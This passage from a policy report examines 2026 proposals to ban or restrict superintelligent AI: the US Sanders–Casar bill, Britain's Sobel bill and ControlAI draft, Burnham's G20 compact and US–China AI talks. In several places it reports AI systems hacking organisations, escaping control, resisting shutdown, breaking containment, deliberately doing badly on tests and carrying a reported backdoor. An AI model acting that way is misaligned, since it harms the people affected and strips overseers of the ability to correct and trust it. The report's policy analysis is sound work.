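Neither the sponsors' release of 3 September nor their summary mentions MIRI, its staff or the book, and the press reports on the bill mention no consultation with MIRI. By contrast, Brad Sherman's office publicly credited Nate Soares with helping on Sherman's bill. MIRI's newsletter shows that the organization was following Sanders by the spring, but gives no evidence that it was advising him.

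The summary of 3 September mentioned only disempowerment, but the text the sponsors later unveiled covered "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", which is closer to MIRI's language. Someone who worked on the bill may have read the MIRI draft, or one of the other groups calling for a ban may have suggested similar words. On this report's scale the link is "shared aim only", and the bill has reached the third step.

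It is unclear whether MIRI supports the bill. In the autumn, MIRI published a policy post by Aaron Scher, which Malo Bourgon, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky endorsed on its behalf. Scher wrote that the policy world had only recently learned of the danger from superintelligence. Another post opened with the statement that "the global conversation on AI has begun" and cited Coxon's resignation, the calls for a slowdown and the summer's incidents.

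MIRI would probably prefer S. 5493 to the narrower bills but still consider it inadequate. MIRI has accepted partial measures before, and this bill includes the ban that the others lack. But in September 2025 MIRI advised against smaller first steps that merely keep a shutdown possible, and its estimates imply that an American pause would gain little time unless other countries joined.

### A narrower ban for the next Congress

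By November Casar was promoting a smaller measure. Early that month he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Eight days later, John Hickenlooper asked Senate leaders to consider such a ban.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would target what may be the fastest route to superintelligence and leave most current uses of AI alone. It would not stop human researchers from training larger models, and it would require the government to see how companies conduct their research. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill. But according to Schlangen, S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

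The new bill would therefore need its own definition. David Abecassis's objection to deterrence applies here too, since companies may automate their research so gradually that no single step clearly violates the ban. Congress could limit the share of research that AI systems may do without human approval, but inspectors would need a reliable way to measure that share. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump could veto whatever they pass, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

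## Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Bill and the government's answer

Two weeks before Sanders and Casar unveiled their text, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to ban superintelligence in Britain. Labour governs with a large majority, so the bill could have passed easily with ministers' support, but they refused to back it. By the end of November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning that AI might advance beyond human control. He wanted the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on safeguards, but he did not propose a ban.

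### The Ten Minute Rule

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law and one opponent speak for as long against it. If the House agrees, the bill receives its first reading, a formality with no debate on the text. MPs often let such bills through whatever they think of them, so the introduction of Sobel's bill is weak evidence of support.

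The main obstacle is the second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principles. The Commons normally keeps only thirteen Fridays a session for bills from MPs outside the government, and the winners of an annual ballot go first. Bills further down the list usually get no debate before the sitting ends, and a single MP can then block them by calling "Object". Ministers can save a bill they support by giving it government time. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report on the bill by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls it "very rare" for private members' bills to become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

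Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. MPs probably did not debate it that day, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

### Sobel's case for a ban

Sobel set out his reasons shortly before he introduced the bill, in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He began with the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and urged the House of Lords to take up the emergency shutdown power he had proposed in March. But he thought this power had limits, because a superintelligent system would resist shutdown, copy itself and improve itself, so he wanted to stop anyone from building one.

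One sentence in the article closely resembles MIRI's language. Sobel wrote that if somebody builds a superintelligence "using anything resembling today's technical methods, nobody will control it". The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that everyone would die if a superintelligence were built "using anything remotely like current techniques". Sobel, or whoever helped him with the article, may have taken the phrase from the book or from campaigners who had read it. He predicted only a loss of control, which is easier to defend in Parliament than a prediction that everyone would die, though he mentioned that scientists and company heads had warned of extinction.

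He quoted only one authority by name, Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientific officer of the government's AI Security Institute. Irving had said that the best plan was not to build superintelligent AI yet, and that "the world should try hard to realise that plan". The choice was shrewd because ministers regularly cite the institute as evidence that they take the risks seriously.

In the Commons on 8 September, Sobel presented superintelligence mainly as a threat to national security. According to Pinsent Masons, he told MPs that it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. He called on them to "take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. He argued that a truly sovereign country could not allow anyone to develop superintelligence. He also praised AI's benefits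 for science and medicine.

Sobel's appeal to sovereignty might win over MPs who distrust international bodies, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of his case. A British ban would not protect Britain from a superintelligence built in California or Shenzhen, as he recognised when he wrote that an international problem needed an international solution. He also conceded that his bill alone might not bring about an agreement.

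### What the draft would prohibit

ControlAI wrote the bill. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group had support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and intended the domestic ban as "a first step toward an international agreement".

The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage British security by neutralising, circumventing or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence, and it sets a much lower bar than the MIRI draft, which requires an ability to destroy humanity. A hacking agent that could evade the intelligence services and cut off a region's electricity might qualify, even if it could do little else.

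Developing, deploying or operating such a system would be a crime. The draft also restricts progress towards one, and requires ministers to list four "precursor skills", which an AI system might exercise without meaningful human direction:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money or credit to pay for infrastructure, staff and other resources
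- designing or obtaining weapons and other dangerous technology.

Anyone who deliberately made a system materially better at one of these would commit an offence. A company that did so by accident could also be guilty. If, for example, it trained a larger general-purpose model that turned out to be better at hacking, a court would presume that the work had created a substantial risk of helping to develop a superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had not properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer with the same expertise would have stopped.

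The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. These would also have to deal with abilities that carry over into the four skills, such as programming, since a model that writes better software will usually be better at finding flaws in other people's. Strict regulations could therefore stop developers from training most new general-purpose models in Britain, while lenient ones would change little. The draft requires the precautions to be proportionate but largely lets the Home Secretary decide how strict they are.

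ControlAI's draft restricts models by their abilities, whereas MIRI and Sanders both limit the computation used in training. The draft would make large suppliers of computing power record who their customers are, how much they use and, if known, what for, but it sets no ceiling. Restricting abilities is better aimed at the danger, since a small model that is good at hacking matters more than a large one that predicts the weather. But inspectors can check a computation limit before training starts, when a model's abilities are still unknown.

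The draft treats automated AI research more severely. It would be a crime to work towards having AI systems do a substantial part of AI research on their own, if they shape its aims or methods without a person's approval before each important stage. Companies could still use AI assistants under close supervision. A laboratory that let agents choose and run their own experiments would be breaking the law, even if superintelligence was still far off.

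### Penalties and inspections

Individuals who broke the main prohibitions, including the one on automated research, could go to prison for life, compared with a maximum of 20 years under the Sanders and Casar bill. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Courts would have to order the models, data and hardware involved to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

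Inspectors could enter a developer's premises and test its models without letting the company watch, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the test. If one of the four skills posed a material risk to national security, ministers could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law. This power resembles Sobel's proposed shutdown power but would also cover systems still in development.

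The offences would apply only to work done in Britain. London-based Google DeepMind might not avoid them by renting computers in America, because the draft counts work as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain. But the company could also move its researchers abroad. Britain would then lose jobs and tax revenue, and the same system might be built elsewhere. This is the most serious objection to a national ban in a country that does not lead AI development, and Sobel's answer is the duty to negotiate.

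### The duty to seek a treaty

Section 32 of the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. The agreement should include restrictions on the precursors, arrangements for verification, inspection and enforcement, and measures to induce other countries to join. The Sanders and Casar bill would also commit the US government to seeking international agreements, but ControlAI's draft is much more specific about their terms. It covers most of what MIRI wants, though it proposes no fixed limit on training runs and does not mention military force.

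Ministers would have to convene or co-convene an international meeting of ministers in each half of the year. They would also have to report to Parliament annually on their progress and state their negotiating objectives in the first report.

The draft bill names only one group of countries to consult, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. China would come under "such other states" as the minister considered appropriate. Starting with allies makes sense if the aim is to build momentum, but MIRI's draft treaty starts with the United States and China.

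### The letter of 11 September

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, signed, as did John McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others.

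In his PoliticsHome article, Sobel had counted more than 125 parliamentarians supporting ControlAI's milder call for binding regulation. Several speakers in the January Lords debates clearly wanted less than a ban. The letter's demand was much stronger, but some of the same people signed it, including McDonnell and Goldsmith. The summer's incidents may have changed some minds, or ControlAI may simply have asked for more.

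The signatories wanted "a coalition of the willing to tackle this national and international security threat". "Coalition of the willing" implies that some governments would begin without the rest. Such a coalition could agree on common rules and put pressure on other countries, but unless the United States and China joined, few of the countries promising not to build a superintelligence would be capable of building one.

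### Why the government refused

The government said the bill was not the right approach. On the day Sobel introduced it, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

The day before, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had given his view of those risks in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to MPs about the summer's incidents. He said they had all happened in testing or development, in some cases after developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards or set tasks that could not be completed as instructed. He said existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He promised better cyber defences and £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other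 on responding to incidents involving AI agents. He did not mention superintelligence or a treaty.

If carelessness caused the incidents, better containment is the obvious remedy and a ban looks excessive, although the AI Security Institute itself had been responsible for one of them. Narayan also reported that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. He conceded that public safety could be at significant risk if abilities outpaced the means of controlling them. Sobel and Narayan disagreed mainly about whether that was likely enough to justify stopping now.

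On the day of the letter, Lord Goldsmith asked what discussions ministers were holding with other governments about regulating superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September, in an exchange published as *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026). He described the AI Security Institute's work with its foreign counterparts and the international testing network that Britain chairs, but did not identify any discussions about regulation. He also repeated the policy ministers had stated in January of regulating most AI "at the point of use", which can do little about a system that escapes from a laboratory before anyone uses it.

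Ministers were less settled than these answers suggest. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour chairman of the Commons business and science committee, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. He also denied writing to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

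### Ben Lake's debate

Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, secured a debate on the emerging risks of advanced AI on 19 November. The Backbench Business Committee, which allots time to subjects that ordinary MPs propose, granted the debate. Such debates let MPs question a minister at length but do not change the law.

Lake had been preparing to raise the subject for some weeks. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) said he would use a debate on the evening of 26 October to press ministers for limits on building superintelligence and a deal with other countries to keep it under control. By November, according to Davies, he was calling for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful systems. He also wanted Britain to use the G20 presidency to lead international cooperation.

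As evidence from the summer and autumn, he cited AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems, and a warning from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic, evidently Jacob Coxon, that superintelligence could threaten human existence within the decade. Burnham had already said that Britain was "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI, but Lake wanted him to go further.

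### Burnham's four principles

Burnham partly agreed eleven days later, on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, on which the chairs of the Commons select committees sit. Byrne asked him about AI that improves itself, and Burnham replied by reading from a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

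The institute also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This undermined Narayan's September reassurance. Existing practices might have prevented the summer's incidents, but the government's own experts could not say that those practices would work on the next generations of models.

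Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on four principles set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham suggested that some might work inside the companies. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

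| | Sobel's bill and the letter | Burnham's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A ban in Britain, then worldwide | No ban; humans must stay in control of AI |
| International agreement | A prohibition, pursued by a coalition of willing countries | A compact on safety among the G20 |
| Verification | Inspections to check that those who join comply | Independent experts who check developers |
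| Countries that stay out | Measures to induce them to join | None announced |
| Action at home | Criminal offences, inspections and emergency powers | A Cabinet committee on AI, more testing and stronger cyber defences |

The signatories got the forum they had asked for but not the ban. If governments took the first principle literally, though, a company would have to demonstrate control before building a much more capable system. On the institute's evidence, no company could do this, so development would have to wait. That would amount to a conditional ban on superintelligence, similar to the one in the Future of Life Institute's statement. Burnham did not draw this conclusion or say what should happen to a developer who failed the test. Without a rule for that case, companies could report the danger, admit the inspectors and continue building the system.

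Burnham's experts would judge whether a company was managing its risks well, while MIRI's inspectors would determine whether a government was keeping its promise not to allow large training runs. Company checks might make treaty inspections easier, because inspectors would gain access and experience, but the US government could not use them to find out whether the Chinese government had a secret project.

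Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would accept the four principles. Burnham answered that even some people in the industry were becoming worried about the pace and thought governments needed to intervene. He did not say that any company had agreed to the principles.

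### Who moved the prime minister

Burnham said the AI Security Institute, the AI companies and conversations with other leaders had prompted his intervention. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. Recent cyberattacks also influenced him. An attack on the work and pensions ministry, apparently aided by AI, had forced services offline the week before, and the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne pointed out that his committee had recommended many of the same principles two weeks earlier.

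ControlAI may deserve some credit for the emphasis on the G20. Burnham told MPs that he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda, the same month the letter asked him to use the presidency. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office by then. But after the events of that summer, any government preparing for a 2027 summit would probably have chosen AI as a subject.

The case for MIRI's influence is even weaker. Neither Sobel's article nor ControlAI's draft mentions the institute, and Sobel's echo of the book shows at most that its phrasing was known in Westminster. The bill therefore belongs in the "shared aim only" category. Burnham's compact is a government position, the highest level on the scale, but it contains no ban or halt and came mainly from his own advisers and the AI companies.

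Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami, where the United States would hand over the presidency. In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the think tank Chatham House, argued that Britain could lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needed the United States and China on board. A modest compact would need their support as much as a treaty banning superintelligence would.

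## The White House, China and the United Nations on an international agreement

MIRI's draft treaty cannot take effect without the United States and China, so what they will accept matters more than any of the bills. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Trump's Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither leader offered to limit AI development, and Trump twice told other governments that he opposed global control of AI.

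### American policy in 2025

The administration had taken this position by February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. The declaration was not binding, so it was far weaker than a treaty.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House presented AI as a race that America had to win, and complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation. MIRI had raised coordination with China when the administration asked for ideas, but the plan proposed no agreement with Beijing to limit AI. It did call for more research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and for location checks on advanced chips, both of which would help anyone who later wanted to enforce such an agreement. The White House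 wanted the checks in order to keep American chips away from rivals, which is also the aim of the Chip Security Act.

That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A day earlier Trump had proposed using AI to check compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons, but he did not treat AI itself as a dangerous technology.

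### Trump's speech to the General Assembly

Trump returned to the subject at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. A UN scientific panel had just produced a brief on how AI agents might escape human control, using the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as its evidence. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that the panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the session with his farewell address to world leaders, calling for more safeguards and for conditions that would allow "the responsible pacing of AI".

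Less than an hour later, Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He conceded that every major new technology brings challenges. But he compared warnings about AI to climate change predictions he considered false, and said the same people were now claiming "that AI is going to kill us all".

This argument attacks the record of the people giving the warning without addressing their evidence. It also misdescribes many of them. Two weeks earlier, the most prominent warnings had come from Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, and from colleagues who still worked there.

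Trump also told the assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was leading China "by a lot", Roll Call reported. Mark Beall had told Congress in 2025 that nobody could win the race to superintelligence. All sides agree that the technology could decide who holds power in the world, but Trump assumes the country that builds it will control it, while MIRI expects that nobody will be in control of it.

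Trump may not have meant superintelligence in MIRI's sense, though. In the same speech he renamed the whole field, because the word "artificial" made it "sound fake". He has said that all American government documents will use "super intelligence" instead, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In this usage an ordinary chatbot is a superintelligence, and a treaty banning superintelligence would ban all AI. Campaigners will have to explain the difference to the administration before they present their demand. Borenstein noted that the leaders who spoke after Trump kept the old name.

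### What Xi's state visit produced

Xi began a three-day visit to Washington that week. Before he and Trump met, Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that had heard Beall's testimony, asked for less: "We urgently need an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards." If Khanna meant that each country should inspect the other's facilities, his request includes international verification, one of the four parts of MIRI's demand. It does not include a ban or a limit on training.

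The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents, but Trump and Xi agreed on neither inspections nor standards. The next exchange was due by November. According to the White House, Xi also accepted Trump's new term, "Super Intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the incident channel and had agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

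The announcement did not make clear how serious an incident had to be, or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. At talks before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. With a threshold that high, a company might lose control of its agents for days without either government having to tell the other, provided the agents did no serious damage.

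Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, to reduce the risk of an accidental war. The hotline did not limit any weapons, and the two governments did not agree to cap their long-range missiles until 1972. The comparison suggests that small agreements can lead to larger ones, but slowly. A nine-year gap offers little reassurance to MIRI, which does not rule out superintelligence arriving within a year or two.

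The channel resembles an early stage of the gradual route that Scher and colleagues outlined in an appendix to the MIRI draft. But the United States and China have not promised each other advance notice of large training runs, which the route also includes. Nothing indicates that either government took the idea from MIRI.

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kratsios supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI, which suggests that the compact Andy Burnham wants from the same group will be hard to secure.

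The AI agreement was part of a summit with modest results. AP's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026) called the visit "heavy on pomp but light on substance" and said its biggest policy announcement was a two-month extension of a trade truce.

### Two American objections

The White House refuses international rules for two separate reasons: Kratsios objects to global governance, meaning control by bodies such as the UN, and Trump does not want the United States to lose its lead in AI.

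MIRI's November 2025 draft partly meets the first objection, because it gives control to the United States and China rather than to a UN-style body. An administration that distrusts the UN but is willing to bargain with Xi might tolerate this structure, although it would still have to let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

The second objection is much harder to answer because a halt would stop American companies from extending their lead, no matter how the council was redrafted or who ran the inspections. An administration that wants to win the race would have to change its mind about the danger before agreeing to a halt.

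### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the preparatory talks, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Exchanging test methods could help inspectors later, since each side would learn how the other judges whether a model is dangerous. But MIRI believes the danger begins during development, before any pre-release test.

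Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump again opposed global regulation of AI at the summit.

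Bessent announced the main result the next day on CNBC, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first applying the agreement to "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later only to the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version would allow an AI system to choose targets within an operation that a person had started. The Chinese state agency Xinhua did not mention a military agreement in its account of the meeting, so only the American side has described its terms.

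The agreement would go further than Xi's understanding with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Neither promise includes a way to verify compliance. A government cannot easily prove that a person made a decision, and a commander who approves an AI system's recommendations in a few seconds is technically involved. The agreement would also restrict how armed forces use AI, not what companies build, while MIRI warns that a superintelligence would act without military authorization.

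BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety management. It added that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but without defining it. Neither Bessent's public remarks nor Xinhua's account supports a claim as broad as the headline's.

Competition continued throughout, and three days before the meeting the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also thought China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. If he is right, China would gain less from an American pause than critics of the Sanders and Casar bill fear. Bessent did not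 draw this conclusion himself, and China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips.

### What China has asked for

Chinese leaders speak far more warmly about international rules than Trump. In October 2023 the foreign ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI. Premier Li Qiang called in July 2025 for a global framework "as soon as possible". Xi went further in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, a few days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and listed laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

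These quotations come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that answers the common objection that China would never cooperate. MIRI argues that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. A treaty would depend on what China is willing to agree to, and the statements vary a good deal in how close they come to supporting a halt.

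| Chinese source | What it asked for or accepted | Nearest part of MIRI's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | A global framework based on consensus, with monitoring and emergency response | Verification, if the monitoring crosses borders |
| Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | Robust rules discussed under the UN, and an end to "reckless competition" | None directly |
| Foreign ministry, October 2023 | Talks on an international institution to govern AI | None directly |
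| Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN, July 2023 | Testing throughout a system's life, and a "stop button" for critical moments | The off switch that MIRI proposes as a fallback |
| Yi Zeng, scientist, 2023 | Signed an open letter for a pause in giant AI experiments | A present halt, but only a temporary one |

In their official statements, Chinese officials support general governance of AI, but they do not call for a ban on superintelligence or a ceiling on training, or offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Yi is the only person in the memo who endorsed a halt of any kind, and he signed as an individual scientist. Ding hoped that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not a Pandora's box, which suggests that he wants to use the technology.

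MIRI concludes only that Chinese officials want to coordinate, and the quotations support that. It also made the memo more careful over time. In the July version, MIRI introduced Xi's speech by saying he had warned that AI could escape human control. By October, it quoted him without that introduction. Still, a legislator who reads the memo alongside MIRI's treaty could easily conclude that China is ready to sign, and MIRI does not warn against that reading.

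The memo also omits contrary evidence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the Chinese government had probably backed CnAISDA, the AI safety institute mentioned in the memo, mainly to gain a part in global discussions. Although Chinese leaders had signalled concern about safety, their immediate priority was to promote AI for economic growth, some of which they would lose under a halt.

The Carnegie analysis predates the incidents of 2026, and official interest in loss of control seems to have grown since then. In September 2026 TC260, China's main body for AI and cybersecurity standards, wrote that AI showed a "self-accelerating trend" that included recursive self-improvement. The committee said the possibility of AI outrunning human control demanded "attention and vigilance". It also discussed reports of models that resisted shutdown, broke containment or deliberately did badly on tests.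 This is the best evidence in the memo, because an official body is describing the same mechanism that worries MIRI. But TC260 sets standards, and it called for vigilance rather than the stop that MIRI wants.

Other signs suggest that the Chinese government is not predicting doom. China's foreign ministry has rejected "fearmongering" about AI, which could refer to talk of extinction or to American warnings about Chinese models. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre in Beijing whose deputy director MIRI quotes, noted that the Chinese government had not published a clear agenda for the dialogue with Washington. It said Beijing wanted technical rather than politicised discussions, and worried that new restrictions on both sides might undermine the talks. For example, the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what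 it called a backdoor in the model.

A country that is behind loses less from a halt than the leader does, so Beijing might sincerely want one. For the same reason, Washington might suspect that China only wants to slow America down. Beijing's statements alone cannot establish whether it is sincere, and former American officials disagree about whether China would comply with a treaty even if it signed one.

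The two governments also prefer different forums. Chinese officials usually want rules made under the UN with every country taking part. Trump rejects that but will negotiate with Xi directly. MIRI's draft follows the American preference, so if Beijing signed, it would have to explain to the many developing countries it courts at the UN why they had no comparable vote.

### The company leaders, the Paris Call and António Guterres

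The day after Trump dismissed AI oversight in his UN speech, the heads of two leading AI companies asked for it. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic went to the UN, where the Security Council was discussing AI. Barrett (2026) noted in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that on the day Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their bill, technology executives were urging the UN to act.

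The appeal was for oversight rather than a ban, and companies have an obvious reason to prefer rules that also bind their competitors. Even so, the appeal made it harder to present international rules as an idea that only outsiders and foreigners support.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading AI powers, the governments that signed had little control over the most advanced development. The companies' signatures may matter more, because three of the largest American developers agreed to some outside testing without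 waiting for their own government.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press countries to meet the deadline. A Secretary-General cannot impose a framework, and the United States and China can each veto binding action by the Security Council. Aaron Scher of MIRI had spoken to Guterres's scientific advisers about verification in late 2025, but there is no sign that the November proposal drew on his advice.

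| Step | Ban | Present halt | Verification | Enforcement against states that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | None | Alerts and exchanges of test methods, without inspections | None |
| US–China understanding on military decisions | None | None | None announced | None |
| Company leaders' appeal to the UN | None reported | None reported | Oversight, in a form not yet settled | None reported |
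| Paris Call | None | None | Outside testing of companies "where appropriate" | None |
| Guterres's proposed framework | None reported | None reported | Independent oversight | None reported |

Verification is the only part of MIRI's proposed treaty that appears in any of the five steps, and it mostly checks companies rather than governments, as in Burnham's compact. None of the steps has a known link to MIRI, and the summer's incidents had given governments enough reason to act even if they had not read the treaty.

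### The closest any government has come

As of early December 2026, no national government is known to have endorsed a treaty banning superintelligence. Canada's government supported stronger UN oversight and signed the Paris Call, but it was individual parliamentarians and the Bloc Québécois who demanded a negotiated ban.

Britain probably comes closest to MIRI's proposal. Its ministers refused to support a ban, but Burnham's compact starts from the principle of human control, which could amount to a conditional ban. Xi has endorsed the same principle in almost the same words, and his support would matter more in practice because Chinese companies could build the most advanced systems, while British companies mostly could not. But Xi has not proposed terms that would force anyone to stop, and the US president, whose agreement he would need, says that America intends to win.
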